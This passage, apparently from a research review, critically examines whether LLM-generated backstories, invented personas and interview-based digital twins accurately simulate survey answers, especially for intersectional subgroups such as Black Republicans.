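Moon and colleagues tested the method on six to eight questions from each of three waves of the Pew panel, which covered food and medicine (Wave 34), politics (Wave 92) and artificial intelligence (Wave 99). They compared the stories with lists of attributes written either as first-person sentences or as questions and answers. The attributes were age, income, education, race and gender, with party added only for the politics wave. They used two base models, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B.

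The main score was the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers to each question, for which lower is better:

| Model | Prompt | Wave 34 | Wave 92 | Wave 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | First-person list | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama | Question-and-answer list | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Llama | Story, maximum-weight matching | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.327 |
| Llama | Story, greedy matching | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
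| Mixtral | First-person list | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral | Question-and-answer list | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Mixtral | Story, maximum-weight matching | 0.257 | 0.408 | 0.353 |
| Mixtral | Story, greedy matching | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| – | Two halves of the real sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, greedy-matched stories did best on all three waves, but they were only 3% to 10% closer than the better list, and their distance was still three to four times the noise floor. With Mixtral, a plain first-person list beat the stories on two of the three waves. These figures don't support Moon and colleagues' claim that Anthology consistently outperforms the other methods on every metric.

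The stories did better on how a person's answers fit together. One measure compares the correlations between questions in the simulated and real samples:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(r^{\text{sim}}_{ij}-r^{\text{real}}_{ij}\right)^2}.$$

Greedy-matched stories had a smaller error than either list in five of the six pairings of a model with a wave, although in one of the five the lead was only 0.002. The other measure, Cronbach's alpha, rises when people who score high on one question also score high on the rest:

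$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right).$$

Here k is the number of questions, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to question i, and the total is each person's summed score. Greedy-matched stories came closer to the real alpha than either list in all six pairings. On Wave 34 with Llama, for example, alpha was 0.708 with stories, 0.681 with the better list, and 0.784 among real respondents. So a story may make a simulated person more coherent even when it barely improves the totals.

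### None of the subgroups was an intersection

Moon and colleagues also scored nine subgroups, using Llama and Wave 34 only. Every subgroup had a single defining trait:

| Subgroup | Better list | Story, greedy matching | Two halves of the real group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.250 | 0.233 | 0.063 |
| All other racial groups | 0.323 | 0.311 | 0.094 |
| Aged 18–49 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.077 |
| Aged 50–64 | 0.258 | 0.242 | 0.092 |
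| Aged 65 and over | 0.318 | 0.303 | 0.102 |
| High school or less | 0.258 | 0.248 | 0.091 |
| At least some college | 0.238 | 0.212 | 0.061 |
| Men | 0.243 | 0.213 | 0.072 |
| Women | 0.280 | 0.263 | 0.070 |

Stories helped all nine groups, which is the paper's best evidence that the benefit extends to subgroups. But the largest gains went to men, people under 50 and people who had attended college, whom the lists already matched best, so the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened for all four traits. This suggests that stories may help groups such as older Hispanic women less, although the table doesn't report results for combinations of traits.

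It can't show much about Black respondents either, because they are in the same category as everyone else who isn't white. The researchers didn't score Democrats and Republicans separately, and the personas for this wave didn't state a party.

### Longer stories and the gap between the parties

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) replaced the single question with a ten-question interview from an oral-history project. They used a second model to filter out answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into irrelevant text such as computer code. This produced about 40,000 stories averaging 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words).

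They asked whether simulated Democrats and Republicans view each other as real ones do. In one Pew survey, people rated both parties on traits such as honesty and intelligence, and members rated their own party about 1.6 points higher than its opponents did. Attribute lists reproduced this subgroup contrast poorly. With Mistral-Small, the best list gave a gap of 0.44 for one party and 0.42 for the other. Anthology's stories raised both gaps to about 1.0, and the longer stories added only slightly more. With Mixtral, Anthology's stories did no better than the lists, at 0.71 and 0.60, but the longer ones reached 1.26 and 1.32. Stories can therefore reproduce much of a contrast that lists miss, though the length needed depends on the model.

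The longer stories improved the simulation of Democrats more consistently than that of Republicans, even though both groups are large and have only one defining trait. Across five base models and three studies of partisan attitudes, the longer stories produced answers closer to real people's than Anthology's stories did in all 15 comparisons for Democrats, but in only ten of 15 for Republicans. With Qwen2.5-72B on the Pew survey, the distance from real answers fell from 0.113 to 0.081 for Democrats but rose from 0.083 to 0.140 for Republicans.

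Kang and colleagues also varied one feature of the stories at a time, using Mistral-Small and a study of how partisans think the other side sees them. Enlarging the pool from 2,500 to 41,000 stories improved the match, mostly for Democrats. Rejecting inconsistent answers reduced the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Lengthening the interview from one question to ten also helped, which they attribute to the narrative's depth. But the sixth question covers the narrator's political views and the seventh covers race in the United States. The ten-question stories therefore contain political opinions that the shorter ones may lack, and a few sentences of opinion might have improved the match as much as the longer narrative did.

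In January 2026, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, tested the interview-style stories on behaviour. In a dictator game, a player divides $10 with a stranger and knows only the stranger's party. In a trust game, whatever the player sends triples in value, and the stranger can return some of it. The researchers measured how much more people sent to members of their own party, then compared three base models with four earlier human experiments. By their main table, stories came closer to the real difference than any of three list prompts in 21 of 24 comparisons. (The count is 20 if a second table is right, because the two give one pair of Democratic and Republican figures the other way round.)

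This is the most consistent result in favour of backstories, but it depended on two other additions to the prompts. One stated the year of the original experiment, and the other, which the researchers call consistency filtering, repeated the persona's identity and party during the simulation. Without them, Mistral-Small's story personas showed almost no favouritism in one trust game, 0.04 for Democrats and 0.05 for Republicans, against real figures of 0.65 and 1.22. A plain question-and-answer list with both additions gave 0.91 and 1.17. The party label may have had much less influence inside a long story until the prompt repeated it, which would be a serious problem for personas with two labels. The study scored only Democrats and Republicans, so it didn't test this.

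### A larger improvement in 2026

Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Anamnesis*, turned the interview-style stories into an open-source website for surveying 34,907 simulated narrators. To check it, they repeated the 2024 comparison on the same three Pew waves with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompt | Wave 34 | Wave 92 | Wave 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person list | 0.258 | 0.346 | 0.277 |
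| Question-and-answer list | 0.235 | 0.392 | 0.180 |
| Story, maximum-weight matching | 0.160 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Story, greedy matching | 0.147 | 0.218 | 0.139 |

Greedy-matched stories were now 23% to 37% closer than the better list, compared with 3% to 10% for Llama in 2024. The design also gives the stories less help, because the prompts can't have contained the matched respondent's attributes. Yu and colleagues matched the narrators to respondents only after the narrators had answered the survey.

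The cause of the larger gain is harder to identify, because the model, the pool and the length of the stories all differ from the original experiment. The interview also covers politics, race, health and vaccination, which overlap with the subjects of the first two waves. The gain was smallest on artificial intelligence, which the interview doesn't cover, but three surveys are too few to support a firm conclusion.

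Yu and colleagues scored only whole samples, so some of the gain could come from more varied answers, as with the attributes tested on divisive questions. Their second test suggests that stories can help even when there is no group to match. Across 49 cartoon caption contests, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 52.0% of its votes to the caption that people preferred, and 59.8% when stories were added.

### Is it the story, the base model or the matching?

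Whether the model is a base or assistant version affects the score far more than the story does. On Wave 34, where lower scores are better, a first-person list scored 0.254 with the base version of Llama-3-70B and 0.462 with the assistant version. For Mixtral, the scores were 0.260 and 0.532. Adding a greedy-matched story to the base models improved their scores by only 0.027 and 0.013. With GPT-3.5, an assistant model, the story made the score worse, from 0.414 to 0.443. Anyone who compared stories on a base model with lists on an assistant model would therefore credit the stories with a difference that came mostly from the model. Moon and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison by using the same base models for both.

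The researchers also tested the matching step by assigning stories to respondents at random. With Llama, the distance on Wave 34 was 0.270 with random matching, 0.229 with maximum-weight matching and 0.227 with greedy matching. Random stories did worse than both attribute lists, so being long and vivid isn't enough to make a life story helpful. The improvements in the paper's abstract, up to 18% in matching answers and 27% in consistency, are the same percentages that the researchers report for greedy over random matching. The gains over attribute lists in this wave were much smaller.

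Random matching removes useful information and can also introduce contradictions. The model still sees the respondent's attributes after the story, so it may read about a young man's first job and then learn that the narrator is a 70-year-old woman. Such contradictions probably cause some of the harm. To find out whether the narrative itself adds anything, researchers would need a control text of the same length that only restates the listed attributes, but none of these experiments included one. In the games study, the comparison without a backstory was just the question-and-answer list.

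Lee and colleagues provide better evidence about errors in matching, although their personas weren't life stories. They used personas from one survey to simulate another. When they assigned the personas to groups by guessed demographics, the personas won only one of 12 tests against a prompt that stated the group's defining trait. Assigning the same personas by people's true demographics reduced the TV in all 12 tests, and the personas then won six. Using true rather than guessed demographics made about as much difference as choosing between a rich persona and a bare label.

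This remedy isn't available for Anthology, because its stories aren't about real people. In one example printed by Kang and colleagues, the narrator was born in India and later refers to "white men like myself". Any racial label for this narrator is a guess, with no record to check it against.

### From the whole sample to thirty people

A better overall match is almost no evidence of a better match for a rare subgroup. If 30 of 2,500 respondents are Black Republicans, simulating all 30 incorrectly would change the full sample's total variation distance by at most 0.012. Good results for Black respondents and for Republicans would be more informative, but a model could still give Black Republicans the answers of Republicans in general.

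The supply of suitable stories is also limited. The seven traits in the Pew data discussed earlier have 21,600 combinations, so even 34,907 stories would provide fewer than two for each if they were evenly spread, and real pools will be far less even. Greedy matching, which can reuse stories, had a lower distance than maximum-weight matching in every comparison above, which Moon and colleagues attribute partly to having too few narrators. They also report poorer matching and lower accuracy for minority groups, which have few members in the pool. Reuse improves the average match, but it could leave thirty Black Republicans sharing a handful of stories, which would remove the variety that the stories were supposed to add.

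The scoring formula creates another problem for unusual people. Suppose a respondent has five traits, and one story's narrator has a 0.9 probability of matching each of them except race, where the probability is 0.1. That story scores 0.066. A second story with a probability of 0.55 for every trait scores only 0.050, so greedy matching selects the first story, whose narrator is very likely of another race.

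The formula also multiplies the probabilities of separate traits, which isn't the same as the probability of the combination. If a story's narrator is equally likely to be a Black Democrat or a white Republican, "Black" and "Republican" each have a probability of 0.5. The story therefore scores 0.25 as a match for a Black Republican, even though neither possible narrator is one. Asking about race and party together would fix this but require more questions.

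Small labeling errors distort rare groups the most. Suppose a pool has 1,000 Black narrators, of whom 100 are Republicans, and the demographic survey mislabels the party of one narrator in ten. It will correctly label 90 of the Republicans but also label 90 of the other 900 narrators as Republicans. Half of the 180 narrators labeled as Black Republicans would then not be Republicans, even if every racial label were right.

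Researchers can reduce these errors by keeping only the stories with the clearest labels. In a pilot test by Lee and colleagues, the model's high-confidence demographic guesses were right 81% of the time, compared with 39% for the rest. But a story may have a clear label because its narrator fits the model's idea of the group. Filtering would then remove a Black Republican who doesn't fit that idea, and the remaining stories could make the group look more uniform and more stereotypical than it is.

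Generating a story to fit each respondent would solve the shortage. Moon and colleagues gave an assistant version of Mixtral each respondent's attributes and asked for a matching life story. The generated stories did better than greedy-matched ones on all three waves when base Mixtral answered the survey, but worse on all three when Llama did. Generated stories also depend even more on a model's associations with the group, and model-written detail can make a simulation worse.

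The Anamnesis website lets researchers request equal numbers of narrators from crossed groups, such as each combination of age and gender, but Yu and colleagues didn't compare those groups with real ones. They already have most of what a first test needs, since 34,905 narrators completed the same politics-wave questions as more than 10,000 real respondents. The test could score the narrators' answers and the list-based ones against the real answers in every two-trait cell, alongside the noise floor. It should require no new survey simulations.

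## What happens when the model makes up the extra detail?

A language model wrote every life story in Anthology, yet the stories often brought simulated answers closer to people's. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that another kind of invented detail had the opposite effect. The more of each persona a model made up, the further the simulated answers moved from those of the real public.

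### From census facts to a biography

Li and colleagues built personas at four levels of detail. The first level contains only basic facts drawn from census statistics, for 1,000 people in each of 48 states. At the next two levels, Llama-3.1-70B extends the list, first with objective facts such as income and education, then with subjective ones such as religion, personality and political views. At the last level, a model writes a free description. One persona might grow like this (the details are invented):

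| Level | Who supplies the new detail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Census facts | Census statistics | Black woman, 58, Georgia |
| Objective facts | A model, choosing from fixed options | Also: widowed, some college, income of $48,000, speaks English at home |
| Subjective facts | A model, mostly in its own words | Also: Baptist, politically moderate, agreeable, rather introverted |
| Free description | A model, starting again from the census facts | "Denise has lived in Macon all her life and is proud of the community garden she started..." |

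The last level starts again from the census facts instead of adding a story to the third level, so Denise could be a moderate at the third level and a liberal at the last. The final step therefore changes the persona's facts and form as well as the amount of detail.

The census doesn't record party affiliation, so a model has to generate it for everyone in the simulated country. The number of Black Republicans then depends on the model's output, which makes the simulation a poor starting point for studying that group.

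### Simulated voters move left

Models then simulated these personas' votes in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The simulated electorate moved left with each level, until the Democrat won every state. In reality, the Republican won at least half of the 48 states in each election.

Li and colleagues also asked the personas questions from OpinionQA, the Pew question set described earlier. The personas' answers became more skewed as the model wrote more of the persona, although the paper shows how well they matched real answers only in charts. The scores cover states and the whole country, so they don't show whether the invented detail skewed the answers more for some subgroups than for others.

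To explain the drift, the researchers analysed the language of the personas and found that it became more positive and more subjective at each level. A language model may associate a cheerful biography about community and personal growth with liberal voters. But the personas also gained political views, religion and personality as they became more cheerful, so the parallel trends don't show that the tone caused the drift.

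Inventing too few conservatives is a simpler mechanism that could produce the same result. Suppose 40% of a state's voters are conservative, and 90% of conservatives and 15% of everyone else vote Republican. The Republican gets 45% of the vote. If the model invents a population that is only 25% conservative, the Republican share falls to 34%, even if every persona votes as a real person with that description would.

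*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (Li and Yao, 2026) reused some of these personas with a different model as the voter. It simulated the 2024 election using 1,000 personas from each of nine states. With census facts alone, GPT-4.1 picked the right winner in every state but Nevada. With the invented objective facts added, it was right in only five, and the simulated vote moved towards the Democrats in all nine. So the drift doesn't depend on one voting model, and it begins before the persona has any stated political views. It's still unclear whether Llama invented too many of the kinds of people who vote Democratic, or whether GPT-4.1 leans further left whenever it gets more facts.

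The census-only personas' score of eight out of nine overstates their accuracy. Six of the states were safely Republican or Democratic, so a model could get those right from the state's name. In California, 98.2% of these personas voted for Kamala Harris and none for Donald Trump, compared with 58.7% and 38.5% of real voters. Even before the model added any detail, every Black persona across the nine states voted for Harris, compared with about 83% of real Black voters.

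Longer personas did better in the same study when the detail came from real people. Li and Yao gave GPT-4.1 33 facts about each of 100 Pew respondents, then added 30 more about their healthcare habits and beliefs. Accuracy rose from 59% to 75% on a question about whether medical treatments are worth their costs, and by five or six points on three questions about vaccines. Some of the added answers were probably close to the questions being predicted, and 100 people is a small sample. But the comparison is a reason to think the problem in the election experiment was more the invented detail than the length of the personas.

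### What models write about intersectional groups

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) provided the first detailed evidence of what a model puts into a persona when it has to portray two identities at once. In *Marked Personas*, they asked GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, to describe people from 15 intersectional subgroups, each combining a race or ethnicity with a gender, such as "an Asian woman". The models supplied all the detail beyond the two labels. The study collected 2,700 descriptions but no survey answers.

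To find the words that set a group apart, the researchers compared how often each word appeared in two sets of descriptions. A later audit prints one version of the formula:

$$z=\frac{\log\dfrac{c_1+p}{N_1-c_1+P-p}-\log\dfrac{c_2+p}{N_2-c_2+P-p}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_1+p}+\dfrac{1}{c_2+p}}}$$

In this formula, c₁ and c₂ are the word's counts in the two sets, N₁ and N₂ are the total word counts of the sets, and p and P are the word's count and the total word count in a larger background collection. Adding the background counts stops a very rare word from looking distinctive by chance. Suppose "resilience" appears 40 times in 10,000 words about Black women, 5 times in 10,000 words about white people, and 50 times in a background of 100,000 words. Then z is about 2.9, above the usual threshold of 1.96. For a combined group such as Black women, Cheng and colleagues kept only words that passed this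 test against both white personas and male personas.

The words for Black women included "strength", "resilience" and "crown". Those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", and those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous". Nearly all the distinctive words sounded complimentary. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the descriptions averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5.

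Cheng and colleagues emphasise that combined groups had distinctive words, not just those listed for their component groups. Their lists support this more for some groups than for others. Of the 20 words listed for Black women, 15 also appear in the list for Black people or the list for women, so most of the description looks like one stereotype added to another. For Latina women, only 8 of 19 words appear in the corresponding lists.

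In these descriptions, the models used both identities heavily. But the models in the Pew study tended to drop one, often race, when they answered poll questions. A model might therefore exaggerate a persona's race in her life story but give it too little weight in her answers. Adding the story wouldn't necessarily fix those answers, because its details about race may have little to do with how Black women answer the question.

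Cheng and colleagues had human-written texts for only two groups, Black and white people, each defined by race alone. The models' descriptions contained more words from a published list of stereotypes than the human ones did, but only the flattering or neutral words, such as "tall" and "athletic". Word lists are a crude test, though, because GPT-3.5's white personas contained more of the words stereotypically associated with Black people than its Black personas did.

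#### Comparing invented people with real ones

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared personas more closely with real people. They asked 126 US adults six questions about themselves, their values, their average day and other parts of their lives. In May 2025 they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions as a persona matched to each participant. The prompt gave between one and six real facts about the participant, starting with race alone, and the model invented the rest.

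The models wrote about "heritage", "resilience" and, for Hispanic personas, "abuela" (grandmother). The participants wrote mostly about work, family and friends, whatever their race. The models' descriptions were also more positive. On one sentiment measure, their Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, compared with 0.48 for what Hispanic participants wrote. Li and colleagues found similarly positive language, but here the comparison with real self-descriptions shows that it was excessive.

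Racially coded words persisted even when the prompt contained all six attributes, and the researchers give this most of their attention. Their averages also show that the extra facts helped:

| | Race only | Race and age | Race, age and gender | All six attributes | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of the texts | 1.621 | 1.648 | 1.691 | 1.713 | 1.910 |
| Departure of racial groups from overall variety | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.337 | 0.314 | 0.105 |

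The first row is the average difference in meaning between texts. (The printed formula can't produce an average much above 1, so the scores are presumably doubled.) The second row compares the variety within each racial group with the variety of all the texts together, so a high score usually means members of a group sound too much alike. Going from race alone to six attributes closed about a third of the gap with real people in the first row and two fifths in the second. Some of this improvement is expected because, with race alone, every Black participant's persona had the same prompt. But a few true facts do seem to make the model rely less on its standard portrayal of a group.

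The personas were also less varied for some groups than for others. When the prompt specified only race, variety was 1.684 for white personas, 1.388 for Black personas and 1.110 for Asian personas. The real groups all scored between 1.857 and 1.974. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report results by race but not for combinations such as Black women, although most of their prompts described such a combination. The study had 28 Black participants, so splitting them by gender would have left very small groups.

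The portraits that models invent can be unflattering. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang and Shi, 2026) audited AI companions with racial personas. Asian male personas scored higher on submissiveness than white male ones, and in models with public weights, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas scored higher on aggression. These scores compare groups of personas and don't measure how any real group behaves.

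Reading the personas may not reveal the problem. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) reports a survey in which people judged model-written personas to be more informative, consistent and clear than ones written by novices, but also more positive and more stereotypical. A researcher who checks only for detail and coherence could easily prefer the more stereotypical set.

### More varied opinions can still be wrong

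Greater variety is one reason to want longer personas. *More Is Not More* (Qiyang Yao, July 2026; not the Yao of the election study) tested how much variety each added layer of detail provides. It compared five depths of persona: no persona; a one-sentence occupation; the occupation plus basic demographics; a fuller profile with income, religion and politics; and that profile plus a biography of about 150 words. The same 20 made-up individuals appeared at every depth except the first.

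Seven chat models answered 100 open-ended questions taken from real user queries, on subjects such as gender politics and religion. Another model extracted each opinion from the answers, and Yao measured how far apart the opinions were in meaning:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\right),$$

where n is the number of opinions and each e is a list of numbers representing one opinion's meaning. If everyone says much the same thing, D is close to 0.

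The occupation alone produced most of the gain in opinion variety on most of the seven models. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location then made opinions less varied on three of them. On those three, assuming no ties, the occupation-only personas gave more varied opinions on at least 80 of the 100 questions. The fuller profile changed average variety by only 0.004. The biography increased variety again on all seven models, but the total gain from no persona to a biography was 13.6%.

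Yao suggests that demographic labels may trigger stereotypes that narrow what the model says. In a small test, human judges more often found the occupation-only answer broader, which fits this explanation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test of basic demographics also added several attributes at once, so we can't tell which of them caused the narrowing.

None of this measures how well the opinions match a population, as Yao acknowledges. The scores could even reward implausible opinions. About 83% of Black voters chose Harris in the 2024 election. If every simulated Black voter chose her, the answers would have no variety, and their total variation distance (TV) from the actual vote would be 0.17, counting all other choices together. If only half chose her, the answers would be far more varied but match the vote less well, with a TV of 0.33. Yao's results give reason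 to doubt that a long biography is an efficient way to get varied answers, but they don't show whether it makes a simulated subgroup more accurate.

### Why did Anthology's invented stories help?

Anthology's stories and the personas of Li and colleagues differ in more than quality, and several of the differences could explain the conflicting results.

Moon and colleagues blame assistant training. In their experience, assistants write evasive life stories and then answer surveys in the same helpful, mostly unemotional voice. Base models did better in the Anthology surveys, which supports the claim about survey answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* also supports it with a wider comparison, in which assistants did worse than their own base models in every family tested and the gap grew with each further stage of training.

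Those results concern the model that answers the survey, not the one that writes the persona. Moon and colleagues base their claim about writing on experience rather than an experiment, and newer assistants fit it only partly. When Bang and colleagues gave two of them Anthology's bare question, the models described themselves as an AI, but the team still obtained 400 backstories from each without any such self-description. So assistants can write life stories, but this doesn't show that the stories are a fair sample of people's lives. The instructions may matter too. Li and Yao report that the prompt for subjective facts asked Llama to be "reasonable and succinct", which probably encourages it to describe a typical person every time.

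Base models also have drawbacks. When *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) had them answer survey questions in free text, only 80% to 84% of the answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B could be matched to one of the survey's options.

The order of the steps also differs. Anthology matches finished stories to respondents, while Li and colleagues give the model the facts first and have it write someone to fit. In principle, the order shouldn't matter. For a story s and attributes A and B,

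$$P(s\mid A,B)=\frac{P(s,A,B)}{P(A,B)}.$$

The left side describes writing stories about Black women, and the right side describes writing stories about everyone and keeping only those about Black women. A model with an accurate picture of people and their lives would produce the same mixture of stories either way.

A prompt that says "You are a Black woman" specifies the narrator's identity, but it also makes her race the first thing the text mentions. People seldom describe themselves that way, as the self-descriptions in *A Tale of Two Identities* show, and texts that do are more likely to be about race. Sampling the narrator's story before specifying her demographics avoids this cue. Stereotypes can still return when stories are matched to subgroups, if a model has to guess the narrator's race from the story.

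Moon and colleagues came closest to testing the order. They compared matched stories with stories written to fit each respondent and got mixed results. But an assistant model wrote the fitted stories and a base model wrote the matched ones, so the two sets differed in both model and order. A clean test would use the same model for both.

Matching itself is better supported, since randomly paired stories did worse than plain lists of attributes. An invented life story therefore seems to help only when something ties it to the right kind of person. Li and colleagues' personas were tied only to a few census facts, which don't determine most of a person's politics.

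The two groups also measured different things. Li and colleagues counted which party won each state, a score that is very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. A two-point shift changes the winner of a state split 51 to 49. Moon and colleagues averaged distances over six to eight questions per survey, so stories could improve the average while still moving some answers to the left. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles brought simulated personality scores closer to human norms, and presents its results with detailed data from real people as the strongest case. However, a simulated population with a realistic spread of personality scores can still contain too many Democrats.

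Anthology's test on political questions couldn't have revealed that problem, because for that survey Moon and colleagues added each respondent's real party to the end of the story. The simulated sample therefore had the right number of Republicans, however liberal the stories were. In the election experiment, by contrast, the model supplied each persona's politics.

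## Does detail taken from real people improve the picture of their groups?

A researcher can avoid personas with invented politics by asking real people about themselves. The model then receives one person's answers and predicts how that person would answer other questions. Researchers call this a digital twin. If the twins of Black Republicans answer as the real people would, averaging their answers should give a better picture of the group than a bare label or an invented biography. Real detail helps models predict individuals, at least on familiar kinds of questions, but there is much less evidence that it helps with groups.

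### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built language-model twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, using a script from an earlier interview project. It asked for their life story and their views on subjects such as race, and added follow-up questions of its own. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They also answered the General Social Survey (GSS) and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

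The repeat shows how predictable people are, since nobody gives exactly the same answers twice. An earlier version of the study, which used GPT-4o, took this into account by reporting a normalised accuracy:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of a person's answers that the twin matches}}{\text{share that the person repeats two weeks later}}.$$

This ratio was 0.83 for twins built from interviews and 0.74 for those built from demographics. The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the raw figures instead. Dividing its averages gives about 0.87 and 0.76, so the newer model improved both kinds of twin, and the gap between them stayed similar.

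The table shows how many of each person's GSS answers the twins matched, and how far the twins' answers as a whole were from the whole sample's. The second measure is total variation distance (TV), averaged over 132 of the 150 questions:

| What the model received | Individual answers matched | TV from the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 0.244 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.271 |
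| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.144 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.125 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.106 |
| (The same people two weeks later) | 79.5% | 0.020 |

Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3% of responses, so the five demographic facts added only about one point. The short self-description did no better, even though participants wrote it themselves. Detail from a real person isn't enough if there is little of it or it has little to do with the questions.

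Some interviews may have revealed answers to the survey questions. Park and colleagues removed 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

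The researchers also compared the best- and worst-matched groups. With demographics alone, the gap between ideological groups was 7.9 points. Interviews didn't change it significantly, but interviews and survey answers together reduced it to 5.2, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. The gap by education fell from 6.9 to 2.7. Interviews widened the gap by race from 1.8 to 3.6 points, but they improved the match enough overall that the worst-matched racial group was matched better than the best-matched one had been with demographics alone.

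Each of these groups was defined by a single trait, and the analysis by race used only three categories: white, Black and other. The study didn't score intersections such as Black Republicans, and with 154 Black participants, it would have had very few of them.

### Nineteen new studies with a less encouraging result

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on questions less closely related to the information used to build them. It used Twin-2K-500 (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. In the dataset's first test, twins had an accuracy of about 72% on held-out questions, which was 88% of the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions again.

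Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then answered as each person's twin. The researchers scored accuracy with partial credit for near misses. They also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question, which shows whether the twins put people in the right order:

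| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of personal answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, which wasn't a significant difference, but they raised the correlation by about a third. (The correlation is above zero even without personal information because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

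Peng and colleagues explain the two results with an example. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given their full records might predict 3 and 5. Both models are one point off each time, so their accuracy is the same, but only the second model's predictions show which person feels less in control. On the real question behind this example, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

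The two studies' results seem to conflict on how much real detail helps, and the difference in their questions is a more likely explanation than the choice of model. A person's life story and other GSS answers reveal a lot about their remaining GSS answers, but a personality test may reveal little about whether they would share an article. The choice of model probably isn't the main reason, because interviews already helped GPT-4o, and Peng and colleagues found no better results overall when they tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

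Park and colleagues' economic games support this explanation. The games were the part of the interview study where the input was least like the task, and their results follow the same pattern as the 19 studies. Giving the model the interview and survey answers didn't reduce its average error, which was 0.29 compared with 0.27 for demographics. But within each game, the average correlation across people rose from 0.04 to 0.11, still far below the 0.44 between people's own choices two weeks apart.

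Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. They examined each trait separately, so the results don't show how accurate the twins were for combinations of traits.

### How much of a long record does a model need?

The full Twin-2K-500 record is about 128,000 characters per person. Peng and colleagues also tried a summary of about 13,000 characters, which replaced many individual answers with statements and scores, such as a percentile on each personality trait instead of the answers to 44 questions. The summary performed about as well as the full record.

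Park and colleagues got a similar result with interviews. Simulations based on bullet-point summaries matched 68.7% of GSS answers, compared with 69.4% for full transcripts, so most of the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said it. Randomly removing 80% of each interview lowered the score to 67.1%, which kept about three quarters of the full transcripts' gain over demographics (60.4%).

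Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, found clearer evidence that summarising lowers accuracy. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey not designed for this purpose, and tested them on 183 held-out questions. They gave three open-weight models either a narrative summary of each person or the survey questions and answers themselves, written as a dialogue. When all the available information was used, every model was more accurate with the dialogue, with and without explicit reasoning.

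The form of the summary may explain the difference. Percentile scores and bullet points can preserve most of the facts in a record, but turning hundreds of survey answers into a narrative probably loses some. Researchers who shorten a record should therefore check what the summary leaves out.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also varied how much of the record the model received. Accuracy and correlation rose with more information, but the gains shrank once the model had about three quarters of the record. At best, accuracy reached 78.8% and the correlation across people reached 0.590. This is three times the correlation in the 19 studies, possibly because the held-out questions came from the same panel as the twins' information. These scores pool all 500 people, so they don't show how well the twins represented any intersectional subgroup.

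### Why better twins can make a worse group

Individual twins are more flexible than group personas, as Kinzinger and Hartmann argue, because researchers can combine them into any segment they like. But a segment built from more accurate twins isn't necessarily more accurate. In the earlier example, the two people's real answers, 2 and 4, average 3. The demographic twins also averaged 3, while the twins with full records averaged 4. If these two people were the whole group, the full records would have improved the ranking of its members but made its average less accurate.

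The same can happen to a subgroup contrast. Here the two people belong to group A, and two more invented people make up group B:

| | Real answers | Demographic twins | Twins with full records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 5 |
| Group B | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 | 4 and 6 |
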